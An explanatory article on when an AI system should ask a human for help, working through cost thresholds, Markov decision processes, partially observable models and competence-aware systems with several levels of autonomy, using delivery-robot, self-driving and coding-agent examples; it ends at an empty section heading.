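# When an AI system should ask a human for help: weighing the cost of assistance against the risk of error in a Markov decision process

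## The choice between asking and acting, and why it needs planning

An AI system that works on someone's behalf can often reach a person, such as an operator watching a fleet of robots, a developer who started a coding agent, or a driver behind the wheel. The system can act on its own judgement or stop and ask. Asking takes the person's time and delays the task, while acting alone risks an error that the person would have caught. Research on planning under uncertainty combines both costs in one calculation to find the behaviour with the lowest expected total.

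Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a road on a university campus. Its cameras show no traffic, but a parked van hides part of the lane. The robot can cross, or it can call a remote operator who has a better view and can tell it when to go. A coding agent faces a similar choice when it is about to delete a directory that looks like leftover build files but might hold someone's only copy of their results. Systems that always ask save nobody any work, but a robot that never asks will eventually cross when a van is hiding an oncoming car.

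### The rule for a single decision

When nothing else depends on the robot's choice, four numbers settle it. Let p be the probability of an error if the robot acts alone, e the probability of an error even after a person has helped, L the loss from an error, and h the cost of help, meaning everything a request costs the person and the task, including time, interruption, effort and delay. Acting alone has an expected cost of pL. Asking has an expected cost of h + eL. Asking is therefore cheaper when pL > h + eL, and dividing by L gives the rule:

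**ask when p > e + h/L**

Suppose an error costs 200, a request costs 4, and a 1% chance of error remains after help. The robot should then ask when its chance of error acting alone is above 0.01 + 4/200 = 0.03. With a 5% chance of error, acting alone costs 10 on average and asking costs 6, so the robot should ask. With a 2% chance, acting alone costs 4 on average and asking costs 6, so it should act alone.

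Both costs must be in the same units, such as seconds or dollars. This is awkward in practice because someone has to decide how many minutes of an operator's time equal one damaged parcel. In *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026), the agent instead seeks support as rarely as possible while controlling the rate of "missed support", meaning cases where it acts alone although support would have improved its output. This replaces the cost assigned to errors with a limit on one kind of error, which someone still has to choose.

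Higher stakes reduce only one part of the threshold. If L rises from 200 to 2,000, h/L falls from 0.02 to 0.002, but e stays at 0.01. However much is at stake, the system gains nothing by asking someone who is as likely to be wrong as it is. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), which concerns classifiers that pass hard inputs to a second classifier, gives a general form of this rule, in which the first classifier hands over an input when the expected reduction in error exceeds the cost of invoking the second. Both classifiers' error probabilities vary from input to input, so low confidence alone is a poor reason to hand over. In the robot's case, fog that obscures its cameras may also obscure the view of the operator who is looking through them.

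In 1970, Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to give a label if declining costs a fixed amount c and a wrong label costs 1. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-class case, where a classifier with c = 0.2 gives a label only if that label's probability is above 0.8. This is the same as the earlier threshold with e = 0 and h/L = 0.2.

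Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied similar reasoning to software assistants. Its example, LookOut, read a user's incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting, and did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar. Horvitz compared the expected utility of the three options and found two thresholds. The program should leave the user alone below the lower threshold, ask between the two, and act above the upper one. The thresholds move with the user's circumstances. For example, unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, so the program then needs a higher probability before it acts.

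In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) tested eight language models on predictions drawn from records of human decisions, such as hotel cancellations and loan approvals. They treated the human as always right, so the best rule is to escalate when the probability of being correct falls below 1 − h/L, which is 75% if an error costs four times as much as an escalation. The researchers gave each model an accuracy figure for its prediction and measured the accuracy at which it escalated half the time. This was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a model from the same family. When the researchers withheld the figure, they could infer the accuracy each model assumed it had, and they found overconfidence in two thirds of the combinations of model and condition.

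None of the eight is a frontier model any longer, so the particular numbers are out of date. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned the small model Qwen3.5-9B on written-out versions of the cost calculation, and it then made essentially every escalation decision correctly, including on a dataset it had not trained on. But the prompt supplied the accuracy figure. Without it, the score fell to about 84% because the model made up a figure. The arithmetic is easy to teach, but a trustworthy estimate of p is much harder to get.

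### Why one decision at a time is not enough

The robot now has a choice of two routes from its depot. The short route has a travel cost of 5 and includes the crossing, where the chance of an error is 5%. The long route has a travel cost of 8 and no crossing. For simplicity, we assume that the operator never errs, so e = 0 and the threshold at the crossing is 4/200 = 0.02.

A robot that takes one decision at a time sets off on the short route, because 5 is less than 8. At the crossing it finds that 5% is above the threshold, so it asks for help, which adds 4 and brings the total cost to 9. Asking is the right choice at the crossing, but the robot should not have gone there. A planner adds up the whole trip before leaving, compares 5 + 4 = 9 with 8, and sends the robot the long way round, where it doesn't need to ask.

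Planning also changes the decision when the crossing is safer. The crossing adds the lesser of 200p and 4 to the short route, and the short route is better only if this is below 3. So the robot should use the crossing only if p is below 1.5%. If p is between 1.5% and 2%, the single-decision rule would let the robot cross unaided, but the planner would still have it avoid the crossing.

In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) simulated a campus delivery robot of this kind. Some of the crosswalks have poor visibility. The robot's model does not represent visibility, so the robot has to learn from people's responses which crosswalks are different. It may learn to take a detour by way of a parking lot.

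A step-by-step rule also overlooks that one answer can be useful more than once. If the coding agent will meet the same kind of directory ten times, and one answer covers them all, it incurs h once and avoids ten risks. With the earlier numbers, the threshold falls from 0.03 to e + h/(10L) = 0.012. At a 2% chance of error, the agent should act alone on a single directory but ask if nine more are coming.

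Help may also be scarce when the system needs it. In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic signals across San Francisco. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. A spike in requests created a backlog, and slow responses added to the congestion. Waymo had set up these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. In effect, h was small when few cars needed help and large when many needed it at once, so no fixed value of h can capture it. Waymo's remedy was to give the cars information about outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

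Sometimes the last good moment to ask for help comes well before the danger. Basich and colleagues also modelled a self-driving car stuck behind an obstacle on a two-way road. The car can stop and wait for approval before it pulls out. Once it is in the oncoming lane, and perhaps another car has moved up behind the obstacle, it can no longer safely stop to wait for an answer.

Whether a system should ask can also depend on what other work it has. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model an agent that lacks a fact which may or may not be in its records, and a person who is available only some of the time. In one of their settings, there is a 50% chance that the records hold the fact, and the person is available half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search the records first. An agent with the same uncertainty but one unit of unrelated work should ask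 immediately, because it can do that work while the person answers.

Finally, L is a simplification. The loss from deleting the wrong directory depends on whether a later step needs the files and how much work it takes to rebuild them. An error puts the system in a different situation, and the loss is the extra cost of continuing from there.

### Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of step-by-step choice that has room for all of this. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give the standard definition, which has these parts:

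- A **state** s describes the current situation, such as "at the crossing".
- An **action** a is something the system can do there, such as crossing or asking.
- The **transition probability** T(s, a, s′) is the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- The **cost** C(s, a) is the expected immediate cost of that action. (Kaelbling and colleagues use rewards and maximise them. Minimising costs comes to the same thing.)

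Under the Markov property, the next state and the cost depend only on the present state and action, so whoever builds the model has to include any relevant history in the state. If an operator's answer stays valid for the rest of the trip, the state has to include whether the system already has it, or the system will incur the cost of asking for it twice.

A **policy** π is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its **value** V^π(s) is the expected total cost from state s onward under that policy. The lowest achievable value, V*(s), satisfies the **Bellman equation**:

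V*(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) V*(s′) ], with the sum over all next states s′

The lowest expected cost from the current state is the cost of the best action now plus the average of the lowest expected costs from the states that action could lead to. Asking a person is another possible action, with its own cost and transition probabilities.

One way to solve the equation is value iteration: start with a guess for every state, put the guesses into the right-hand side, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. In the route example, let an accident cost 200 and end the trip. Starting from zero everywhere, the values develop like this:

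| State | Initial guess | After 1 sweep | After 2 sweeps | After 3 sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 0 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Crossing | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Depot | 0 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

After one sweep, the estimated cost at the crossing is still zero because it does not yet include the cost of an accident. The second sweep compares crossing alone, with an expected cost of 0.05 × 200 = 10, with asking for help, which costs 4. The estimate at the depot includes the cost of help only after the third sweep. The short route then costs 9 and the long route 8, so the long route is better, and further sweeps change nothing.

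The single-decision threshold is a special case of the same equation. Write V(error) and V(success) for the expected future costs after the two outcomes. Acting alone costs pV(error) + (1 − p)V(success), and asking costs h + eV(error) + (1 − e)V(success). Asking is cheaper when

(p − e) × [V(error) − V(success)] > h

which is the earlier rule with L replaced by a difference between two futures. The old rule is fine when someone has worked out that difference properly, and planning is the way to work it out.

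Tasks with a natural end, such as delivering a parcel, suit a version of the MDP called the **stochastic shortest path problem**, in which the system must reach a goal state at the least expected total cost. Once it reaches the goal, it stays there and incurs no further cost. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis treat this as a generalisation of finding the shortest route on a map, where every action has one certain result. They call a policy proper if it reaches the goal with probability one from every starting state. Under mild technical conditions, if at least one proper policy exists and every improper policy has infinite cost from some state, the Bellman equation has a unique solution and value iteration converges to it from any initial guess.

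The condition on improper policies matters in practice for systems that ask for help. Suppose the robot could wait at the crossing forever at a cost of 0. Asking costs 4, so the optimal plan would be to wait and never deliver anything. A model of help therefore has to assign a cost to delay. Basich and colleagues start from a stochastic shortest path problem, add a choice among several levels of autonomy, and include the cost of human assistance in the total that the plan minimises.

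### When the system cannot see the state

An MDP assumes that the system always knows which state it is in. The robot behind the van does not, and neither does the coding agent looking at a directory with an uninformative name. A **partially observable MDP** (POMDP) adds a set of observations and, for each action and resulting state, the probability O(s′, a, o) of each observation o. In place of the true state, the system keeps a **belief** b, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. After action a and observation o it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

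b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b), with the sum over all previous states s

Suppose the coding agent believes there is a 10% chance that someone needs the directory. It asks a developer, who answers correctly 95% of the time, and the developer says nobody needs it. The probability that someone needs it falls to (0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9), or about 0.6%.

A POMDP does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. As Kaelbling and colleagues point out, most actions do some of both. For example, a robot that stops to ask a question is delayed, and one that drives on may discover a dead end by crashing. Finding the best policy means weighing the information an action provides against its other effects. This involves something like calculating the **value of information**, the expected improvement in a decision from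 learning something before making it.

In the directory example, deleting files that someone needs costs 200. Keeping files that nobody needs costs 10, because the disk stays full and a job runs late. The other two outcomes cost nothing. If the chance that someone needs the files is 10%, the expected cost is 0.1 × 200 = 20 for deleting and 0.9 × 10 = 9 for keeping, so without more information the agent keeps them. If it could learn the truth first, it would choose correctly either way and incur no cost, so the information is worth 9. If a reliable answer costs 4, the agent should ask.

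If the chance that someone needs the files is 1%, deleting them costs 2 on average, so an answer is worth only 2 and the agent should delete without asking. If the chance is 70%, keeping the files costs 3 on average, and the agent should keep them without asking. Asking is worthwhile only between 2% and 60%, two thresholds of the kind Horvitz found. An answer is most valuable when the chance is just under 5%, where the agent is about 95% sure that nobody needs the files. The decision to ask should depend on how much a wrong choice would cost and whether an answer would change the choice. A system that asked whenever its belief was near 50% would often ask at the wrong time.

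The Bellman equation also applies to POMDPs, with beliefs in place of states. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) compares a policy planned this way with a one-step rule. The data are simulated, and the helper is a stronger language model rather than a person. A weaker model produces each answer in 40 steps, and every step gives a noisy signal of whether the answer will be right. The weaker model is right 60% of the time and the stronger one 90%. Handing over to the stronger model costs 0.15, a wrong answer costs 1, and each further step costs 0.002.

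At the last step, both policies use the single-decision threshold and hand over if the chance of success is below 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75. Before that, the one-step rule compares handing over now with finishing alone, and ignores the option of waiting for one more signal. Its threshold at the first step is 0.828, well above the initial 60% chance of success, and it hands over 62% of queries at that step. The planned policy keeps its threshold below 0.1 until the final step, because waiting carries a small penalty and brings evidence. Overall, the one-step rule hands over 68% of queries and gets 93.4% of final answers right. The planned policy hands over 40%, gets 96.0% right and spends less on computation.

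Those gains depend on the belief being accurate. Shaikh also ran simulations in which some of the weaker model's failures produced the same signals as successes. When 30% of failures did so, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the share of queries handed over fell from 47% to 37%.

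## A planning model with several levels of autonomy

The robot at the crossing could either cross alone or ask for help. People can also help in ways that take less effort than doing the job themselves. A driver can keep both hands near the wheel while the car overtakes a truck. A developer can approve a coding agent's command in advance, or watch it run and stop it if something looks wrong. In the **competence-aware system**, which Basich and colleagues introduced in 2020, the planner chooses each action together with a **level of autonomy**, which determines how the human is involved in carrying it out. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022) extended the model and proved several of its properties. The model combines three smaller models of the task, the levels of autonomy and the human.

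### The three component models

The **domain model** describes the task with no human available to help. It is an ordinary stochastic shortest path problem, with transition probabilities T and costs C. In the running example, the self-driving car is stuck behind a parked truck and can stop, edge out to see whether anything is coming, or go.

The **autonomy model** starts with a list of levels. The usual four are:

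| Level | What the human does | Signals the system can receive |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Carries out the action | No feedback |
| Prior approval | Says yes or no before the action starts | Approval, disapproval |
| Supervision | Watches, ready to take over | Override, no feedback |
| Unsupervised | Nothing, though a person may be present | Override, no feedback |

Designers choose the levels to suit the task. When Basich and colleagues simulated the overtaking manoeuvre itself, they left out the level that requires prior approval, because the car makes a new decision every second or so and asking before each one would be impractical or even dangerous. The levels also don't have to be ordered from less autonomy to more. For example, a passenger who can see the road and a remote operator with a traffic map offer different kinds of help, and neither is better for every task.

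The second part of the autonomy model is the **autonomy profile** κ(s, a), which lists the levels permitted for each state and action. Some restrictions are permanent. For example, the law may forbid a car to drive itself in a school zone, snow may block its sensors, and handing control to a drowsy driver would be unethical. Other restrictions are tentative, and people may relax them as the system gains experience. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (2020) makes the profile a constraint on the search for the lowest-cost policy, so a policy may never use a forbidden level, even if doing so would lower its cost.

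The system can follow the profile without any information about why a level is forbidden. A robot that cannot detect black ice can still follow a rule against crossing alone on winter mornings. The profile would be unnecessary if people reliably overrode every action that broke a rule, but the operator would then do all the work of keeping the system within bounds. A strict profile moves some of that work to the designers.

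The last part is the **cost of autonomy**, μ, which covers the costs of using a level other than those of the action and those to the person. For example, a car that needs approval from a remote operator may have to wait for one to become free, and a robot may use more energy at a level that requires more precise sensing.

The **feedback model** describes the human, and it also has several parts:

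- The **feedback signals** are the discrete responses that the system can record. The usual four are approval, disapproval, override and no feedback.
- The **feedback profile** λ gives the probability of each signal, given the state, the action and the level of autonomy.
- The **human cost** ρ is what the person gives up by helping, including time, effort and stress. Watching a car turn left takes less out of a driver than making the turn, even if both take ten seconds.
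- The **human transition function** τ(s, a, s′) gives the probability of each next state when the human takes control while the system is attempting action a.

With exact values of λ and τ, the system could solve the model as an ordinary planning problem. In practice, it has to estimate both from the responses it receives.

### What happens next at each level

The combined model needs a transition probability for every action at every level. For an attempt to carry out action a in state s, the chance of ending up in s′ is:

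- **Manual control:** τ(s, a, s′)
- **Supervision:** λ(no feedback) × T(s, a, s′) + λ(override) × τ(s, a, s′)
- **Unsupervised:** the same expression as for supervision, but with a lower chance of an override, often zero
- **Prior approval:** λ(approval) × T_sup(s, a, s′) + λ(disapproval) × [s′ = s]

T_sup stands for the whole supervision expression. The bracket equals 1 if the state has not changed and 0 otherwise, because a refused action leaves the system where it was. The equations leave out the time a handover takes.

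The two versions of the model differ in what happens after a human approves an action. In the 2020 version, the approved action follows the domain model with no further human involvement, while in the 2022 version it runs under supervision, so the same person can still intervene.

A state in the combined model consists of the domain state and the level at which the system last acted. One of the two reasons Basich and colleagues give for including the previous level is that people respond differently depending on what they were just doing. A driver who has been supervising for the last minute understands what the car is doing, and may be less likely to grab the wheel than one who has just looked up from a phone. Under the Markov property, λ can depend on the previous level only if the state includes it.

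The other reason is that switching back and forth is tiresome for people, so designers may want to assign it a cost. Suppose each change of level costs 1 and each step of supervision costs 1. A car has two risky steps ahead with one safe step between them. Dropping supervision for the safe step and then resuming it costs 2, whereas continuing to supervise costs 1. With three safe steps between them, continuing costs 3, so the car should let the driver rest. The planner can make this comparison only if it keeps track of the car's previous level.

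With four levels of autonomy, the planning problem has four times as many states and four times as many actions, so there are 16 times as many state-action pairs to evaluate.

The model has three kinds of cost, C, μ and ρ, and the planner needs a single number to minimise. The usual choice is a weighted sum. If l is the previous level and l′ the new one, the Bellman equation becomes

V*(s, l) = min over permitted a and l′ of [ w₁C + w₂μ + w₃ρ + Σ T(s′) V*(s′, l′) ]

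where T(s′) is the probability from the list above. The weights decide how many seconds of delay are worth one second of somebody's attention. Designers could instead rank the costs in order of priority, or put a cap on one of them, but Basich and colleagues caution that the properties they prove for the weighted sum might not hold then.

### One risky step at four levels

Suppose a step costs 1 and has a 5% chance of failing, and a failure does damage of 100. We can take the human costs from the simulated navigation tests of Basich and colleagues. Manual control costs the person 10, giving approval costs 2, and supervising costs 1. A refusal adds 3, and an override adds 10 because the human then finishes the step.

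We assume for now that the human makes no mistakes. As an approver, the human refuses all the attempts that would fail and no others, and the system then hands the step to them. As a supervisor, they take over in the same cases.

| Level | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Manual control | 1 + 10 | 11 |
| Unsupervised | 1 + 0.05 × 100 | 6 |
| Prior approval | 1 + 2 + 0.05 × (3 + 11) | 3.7 |
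| Supervision | 1 + 1 + 0.05 × 10 | 2.5 |

If the only options were manual control and acting alone, the single-decision rule would apply with a threshold of 10/100, or 10%. At a 5% risk, the system would act alone, causing an average of 5 in damage. Supervision cuts the total from 6 to 2.5 because the person gives a little attention every time and does the hard work only when needed.

The ranking depends on p, the step's chance of failure. Acting alone has a cost of 1 + 100p and supervision has a cost of 2 + 10p, so supervision has the lower cost once p is above about 1.1%. Manual control becomes the best choice only when p is above 90%, where the supervisor would have to take over nearly every time. Approval has a cost of 3 + 14p, which is always more than supervision. With a perfect human, there would be no reason to ask for approval.

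Real supervisors miss things. If this one catches only a share c of the failures, the caught ones cost 10 each and the missed ones 100 each. Supervision then costs

2 + 0.05 × [10c + 100(1 − c)] = 7 − 4.5c

Supervision costs more than approval, which costs 3.7, if the supervisor catches less than about 73% of failures. The cost of supervision is 2.95 if the supervisor catches 90% of failures and 4.3 if they catch 60%. If they catch less than 22%, the system would do better alone, because the person's attention costs more than it saves.

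The same person might do worse as a supervisor than as an approver, because someone approving a command can take a minute to read it, while a supervisor may have a second to notice a problem and react. But a person can also do better as a supervisor. Nobody can see the oncoming car until the self-driving car has edged out from behind the truck, so a driver asked for approval beforehand has little information. Approval suits failures that a careful person can foresee, such as deleting the wrong directory, and supervision suits those that become visible in time to stop them.

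Supervisors also take over when nothing is wrong. Let v be the total rate of overrides, including false alarms, and assume again that the supervisor catches every failure. Supervision then costs 2 + 10v. At v = 0.05, every override is justified and the cost is 2.5, as before. Above v = 0.17, approval costs less than supervision if the approver makes no needless refusals. Above v = 0.4, supervision costs more than acting alone. At that rate, the supervisor takes over needlessly seven times for each real failure.

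The 2022 change to the approval level matters when the approver is fallible. Suppose the approver spots 80% of failures in advance. If nobody watches afterwards, as in the 2020 version, the remaining 20% cause their full damage and the expected cost is 3 + 0.04 × 14 + 0.01 × 100 = 4.56. If the same person then supervises and catches 80% of the remaining failures, the last term falls to 0.01 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100) = 0.28 and the total to 3.84. This assumes that the original cost of 2 also covers the supervision.

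The best plan also depends on w, the weight given to human costs. If these include both the supervisor's attention and the effort of an override, supervision by a perfect human costs 1 + 1.5w. When w is more than about 3.3 times its original value, the planner lets the car drive alone despite the accidents, so whoever sets w is deciding, knowingly or not, whether to accept them.

The supervision equation multiplies the chance of no feedback by the ordinary T, which still includes a 5% chance of failure, so overrides are independent of whether the step was about to fail. With a 5% override rate, it gives 2 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 100 = 7.25, which is worse than acting alone. To get 2.5, the designer has to split the step in two, with an intermediate "trouble visible" state that has a high override probability. The model captures the value of the human's judgement only if it has separate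 states for the situations the human can tell apart.

Basich and colleagues assume that the domain model is sufficiently correct wherever the human permits the system to act autonomously, and that the human understands the system well enough to prevent it from attempting actions it cannot perform.

Their own tests make little use of the middle levels. The simulated humans follow fixed rules, apart from some random noise, and either always or never object to an action in a given situation. Once the system knows those rules, the best level is always manual control or no supervision, because of the costs above. If an override is certain, supervision costs 12 and manual control costs 11. If an override is never needed, supervision costs 2 and acting alone costs 1. Approval and supervision are worth using when the system cannot tell in advance whether an override will be needed.

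### What "competence" means in this model

Basich and colleagues define **competence** as the level of autonomy with the least expected cost if the system knew the human's true response probabilities. In symbols, the competence for action a in state s is

χ(s, a) = the level l that minimises q*(s, (a, l))

where q* is the expected total cost of taking action a at level l now and following the best policy afterwards. The minimum is over all levels, including any that the autonomy profile forbids, so a system may be competent to act unsupervised before anyone has allowed it to.

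This differs from ordinary usage, in which competence is how well someone performs. The idea comes from thinking about human workers. A competent new employee knows which jobs to do alone and which to take to a colleague, and need not be able to do everything unaided. In the worked example, the system's competence is the supervision level if its supervisor catches 90% of failures and the prior approval level if the supervisor catches 60%, even though the car and its 5% failure rate are the same in both cases.

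A system's competence is therefore limited by what the human believes it can do. Suppose a system has every level except unsupervised operation and never fails at a particular step. With a person who trusts it and never intervenes, supervision costs 2, so the system's competence is supervision. If a distrustful person instead takes over 95% of the time and refuses 95% of approval requests, supervision costs 2 + 9.5 = 11.5 and approval costs 3 + 0.95 × 14 = 16.3. Manual control costs 11, so the system's competence is manual control, even though it would never have made a mistake. Explaining the system to that person could raise its competence without changing the system itself.

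Too much trust has the opposite effect and is more dangerous. Suppose the domain model doesn't include black ice. The planner assigns no risk to an icy road and relies on people's objections to correct this. If the driver doesn't know about the ice and never intervenes, unsupervised operation has the lowest cost, and under the definition the car is fully competent to drive there.

The main alternative is to define competence by results. In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, a robot simulates its task many times before starting and compares the outcomes with a standard the user sets, such as finishing within 60 seconds. This produces a score between 0 and 1, which is close to 1 if most of the predicted outcomes meet the standard. During the task, the robot checks its observations against its predictions and recalculates the score when an observation is surprising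 enough. A human supervisor sees the score and decides how much autonomy to allow. The design addresses the concern that a supervisor who misjudges what the robot can do may push it past its limits. Conlon (2025), in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, applied outcome-based assessment to an uncrewed aircraft and found that it could capture changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve critical parts of its mission.

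The advantage of such a measure is that a supervisor's nervousness does not lower it, and it can be used to warn a supervisor who is too relaxed. The level with the lowest expected cost is of little use to two companies that want to compare their delivery robots, or to a regulator that wants to know how often a robot hits something.

But an error rate alone does not determine which level to use. In the example, at a 5% chance of failure, supervision is the best level if a failure costs 100. If a failure costs 10, acting alone costs 1.5 and is the best level. Choosing a level from the error rate alone requires a cutoff, and Basich and colleagues chose their definition partly to avoid arbitrary cutoffs. The 1.1% threshold calculated earlier is not arbitrary, but calculating it required the costs and assumptions about the supervisor, the same information their definition uses.

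Error rate should be kept distinct from competence, since it is an input to the domain model, while competence is a result of planning that takes the human into account. Defining competence by lowest cost is right for choosing a level of autonomy, but the word "competence" can mislead. A report that a car has reached full competence on some road could mean that it drives well there, or only that its driver has stopped objecting. Anyone who deploys such a system should therefore also measure its errors by a method that does not depend on the same person's feedback.

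### When no plan exists

Adding a human to a stochastic shortest path problem can leave it without a proper policy, one that is sure to reach the goal. Basich and colleagues prove this with a system whose only level of autonomy requires human approval before every action. If the human always refuses, the system never leaves its starting state, so no policy reaches the goal.

The costs in the example show how the problem builds up. Suppose the system can only ask for approval, and the human refuses each request with probability r. An attempt costs 3, a refusal adds another 3, and then the system has to try again. The expected cost satisfies V = 3 + r(3 + V), which gives

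V = (3 + 3r) / (1 − r)

The cost is 9 at r = 0.5, 57 at r = 0.9 and 597 at r = 0.99, and it grows without limit as r approaches 1.

The remedy is to include a level at which the task always gets done, even if the cost is high. Manual control is such a level if the human can complete any action. In the example, it caps the expected cost of the step at 11, and a system that predicts a refusal will choose it immediately.

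A second problem is that a refusal returns the system to the same state, where the model gives it the same chance of a yes as before. By the same formula, if r = 0.5, asking until the answer is yes costs 9 on average, while asking once and then handing over costs 3 + 0.5 × 14 = 10. Repeated asking has the lower expected cost for any r below about 0.57. A real person who has just refused will probably refuse again, but the state records only the level of the last action, not the answer. In their navigation tests, Basich and colleagues require the system to choose a different action after a refusal. Another remedy would be to add the refusal to the state.

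Manual control guarantees a way to reach the destination only where the autonomy profile permits it. One of the ethical restrictions mentioned earlier forbids the car from handing control to a drowsy driver. If the driver is drowsy and the car is not allowed to continue alone, there may again be no way to reach the destination. The designer then has to provide another acceptable ending, such as pulling over and stopping.

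The guarantee also requires a human who can do the job. In *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, Costen, Rigter and colleagues criticise the 2020 model for assuming that the human driver is always perfect. A planner that assumes this will sometimes hand over control when the machine would have done better. The 2022 version can model human error, because τ can include bad outcomes, but its tests still assume that a human who takes over completes the manoeuvre. If the human in the worked example also failed 2% of the time, manual control would have an expected cost of 13.

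### Human costs that build up

Repeated handovers get harder on an operator, but the model's human cost ρ doesn't capture this. It depends on the current state and action and on the new and previous levels of autonomy. The cost can therefore differ between an operator who has just been driving and one who has just been resting, but it can't reflect whether the operator has driven for one step or ten in a row. Basich and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, giving fatigue from repeated manual control and frustration from constant switching as examples of costs that break the Markov property. They call the previous level a coarse approximation.

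Fatigue also makes people worse at helping. In the worked example, supervision is the best level at the start of the day, when the supervisor catches 90% of failures. By the end of the day the supervisor catches 60%, and supervision is worse than approval, provided that tiredness affects approving less.

The direct solution is to include fatigue in the state. Seraj, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) did this in *Fatigue and task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification*, where a human and a program sort cases into two classes, as a radiologist and a program might classify scans. In their simulation, 20 cases arrive at each of ten stages, and the program decides which to refer to the human. Fatigue has four levels, from 0 (fresh) to 3. If the program refers no more than five cases, a fresh person has an 80% chance of staying fresh, and a person at level 2 has a 30% chance of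 recovering to level 1. If it refers more than 15, a person at level 2 always moves to level 3 and cannot recover.

The effect on accuracy is large. By their formulas, a fresh person with five cases identifies about 79% of the positive ones and wrongly flags about 17% of the negative ones. At level 3, the figures are about 52% and 47%, little better than chance.

Seraj and colleagues compared a planned policy with a one-step policy, which minimises only the immediate cost. The one-step policy accounts for the person's current fatigue but not for how the next batch will change it. The two policies had about the same cost over a few stages, but the planned policy had a significantly lower cost over longer periods. In a sample run, the one-step policy kept referring cases to the person until their fatigue reached level 3. The planned policy referred fewer cases, so the program made slightly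 more errors and the person made far fewer.

Those simulations assume that the program can measure how tired the person is with a questionnaire or a sensor. Costen and colleagues treat fatigue as hidden. In their example, a drone controlled by either a human or an autopilot must take a good photo at each of four places. An alert human gets a good photo 90% of the time, a tired human 30%, and the autopilot 60%. For the next photo alone, the human is the better choice if they are less than 50% likely to be tired.

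The system estimates that chance from the results. If it estimates a 20% chance that the human is tired, and the next photo is then bad, Bayes' rule raises the estimate to (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 64%. One bad photo is enough to make the system switch to the autopilot. In simulation, this approach used less fuel than a planner that assumed the human tires after a fixed number of tasks. The difference was much larger when the human tired sooner than both planners initially assumed, because this approach could correct its estimate from the results.

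Adding hidden fatigue to a competence-aware system is harder than adding it to a model that only chooses who is in control. Four levels of fatigue quadruple the number of states, and the system can no longer determine which one it is in. Basich and colleagues identify two difficulties with partial observability in general. When a person overrides an action, the system cannot be sure which state prompted the override, so it cannot determine what to learn from it. They also define competence for individual states, so its meaning is unclear when the system has only a belief about its state. A 2023 dissertation, *An Introspective Approach for Competence-Aware Autonomy*, extends the model to partially observable settings and, separately, to several human operators whose condition changes at random.

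## Learning how people respond to requests and actions

A competence-aware system has to estimate the feedback profile λ, the probability of each human response, from the approvals, refusals and overrides it records as it works. In Basich and colleagues' experiments, this creates no extra work for people, because every signal comes from help they were already giving.

### Counting responses

The simplest method is to count overrides. If a car has attempted a step 20 times under supervision and the driver has taken over twice, the raw override rate is 2/20, or 0.1. Raw rates are misleading when there are few attempts. After one attempt without an override, the rate is zero, and a planner that used it would treat an override as impossible.

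To avoid this, the system can start from a uniform prior, which treats every possible override rate as equally likely before the first attempt. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary attempts to the record, one with an override and one without:

**estimated override rate = (overrides + 1) / (attempts + 2)**

Two overrides in 20 attempts give 3/22, or about 0.14. This is a rough estimate, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. With 20 overrides in 200 attempts, the estimate would be 0.10 and the standard deviation 0.02. If a level of autonomy has k possible signals, the formula adds 1 to the count of each signal and k to the number of attempts. The system can estimate the human transition function τ in a similar way, by counting how often people leave it in each state after they take over.

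The planner then solves the problem again with the new estimates. In the earlier example of one risky step, supervision costs 2 + 10v, where v is the override rate, and asking a reliable approver costs 3.7. With v at 3/22, supervision costs about 3.4, so the car attempts the step under supervision. If the driver then takes over in three of the next five attempts, the estimate of v rises to 6/27, or about 0.22. Supervision now costs about 4.2, so the car asks for approval instead. If a detour costing 3.5 is also available, the car still chooses supervision at first but takes the detour after the update.

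Basich and colleagues saw such shifts when they simulated a delivery robot that made the same trip repeatedly. On its first trip, the robot asked for approval for 46% of its actions. By the 25th, it asked for approval for only 12.5% and carried out half of its actions under supervision. By the 150th, it did 87.5% alone and left the rest to the human.

Counting gives old and new responses equal weight, which is a problem if the person's behavior changes. Suppose a nervous driver takes over in 8 of the first 20 attempts and in none of the next 20. The estimate from all 40 is 9/42, or 0.21, but from the last 20 alone it is 1/22, or 0.05. In their 2022 navigation tests, Basich and colleagues simulated a person who initially gave the appropriate response 60% of the time and improved by ten percentage points with each trip. The system learned the right levels of autonomy about as quickly as it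 did with someone who was 90% or 100% consistent from the start. It needed roughly twice as many signals from a person who stayed at 80%. This suggests that brief early confusion does less harm than permanent inconsistency.

### Pooling similar situations

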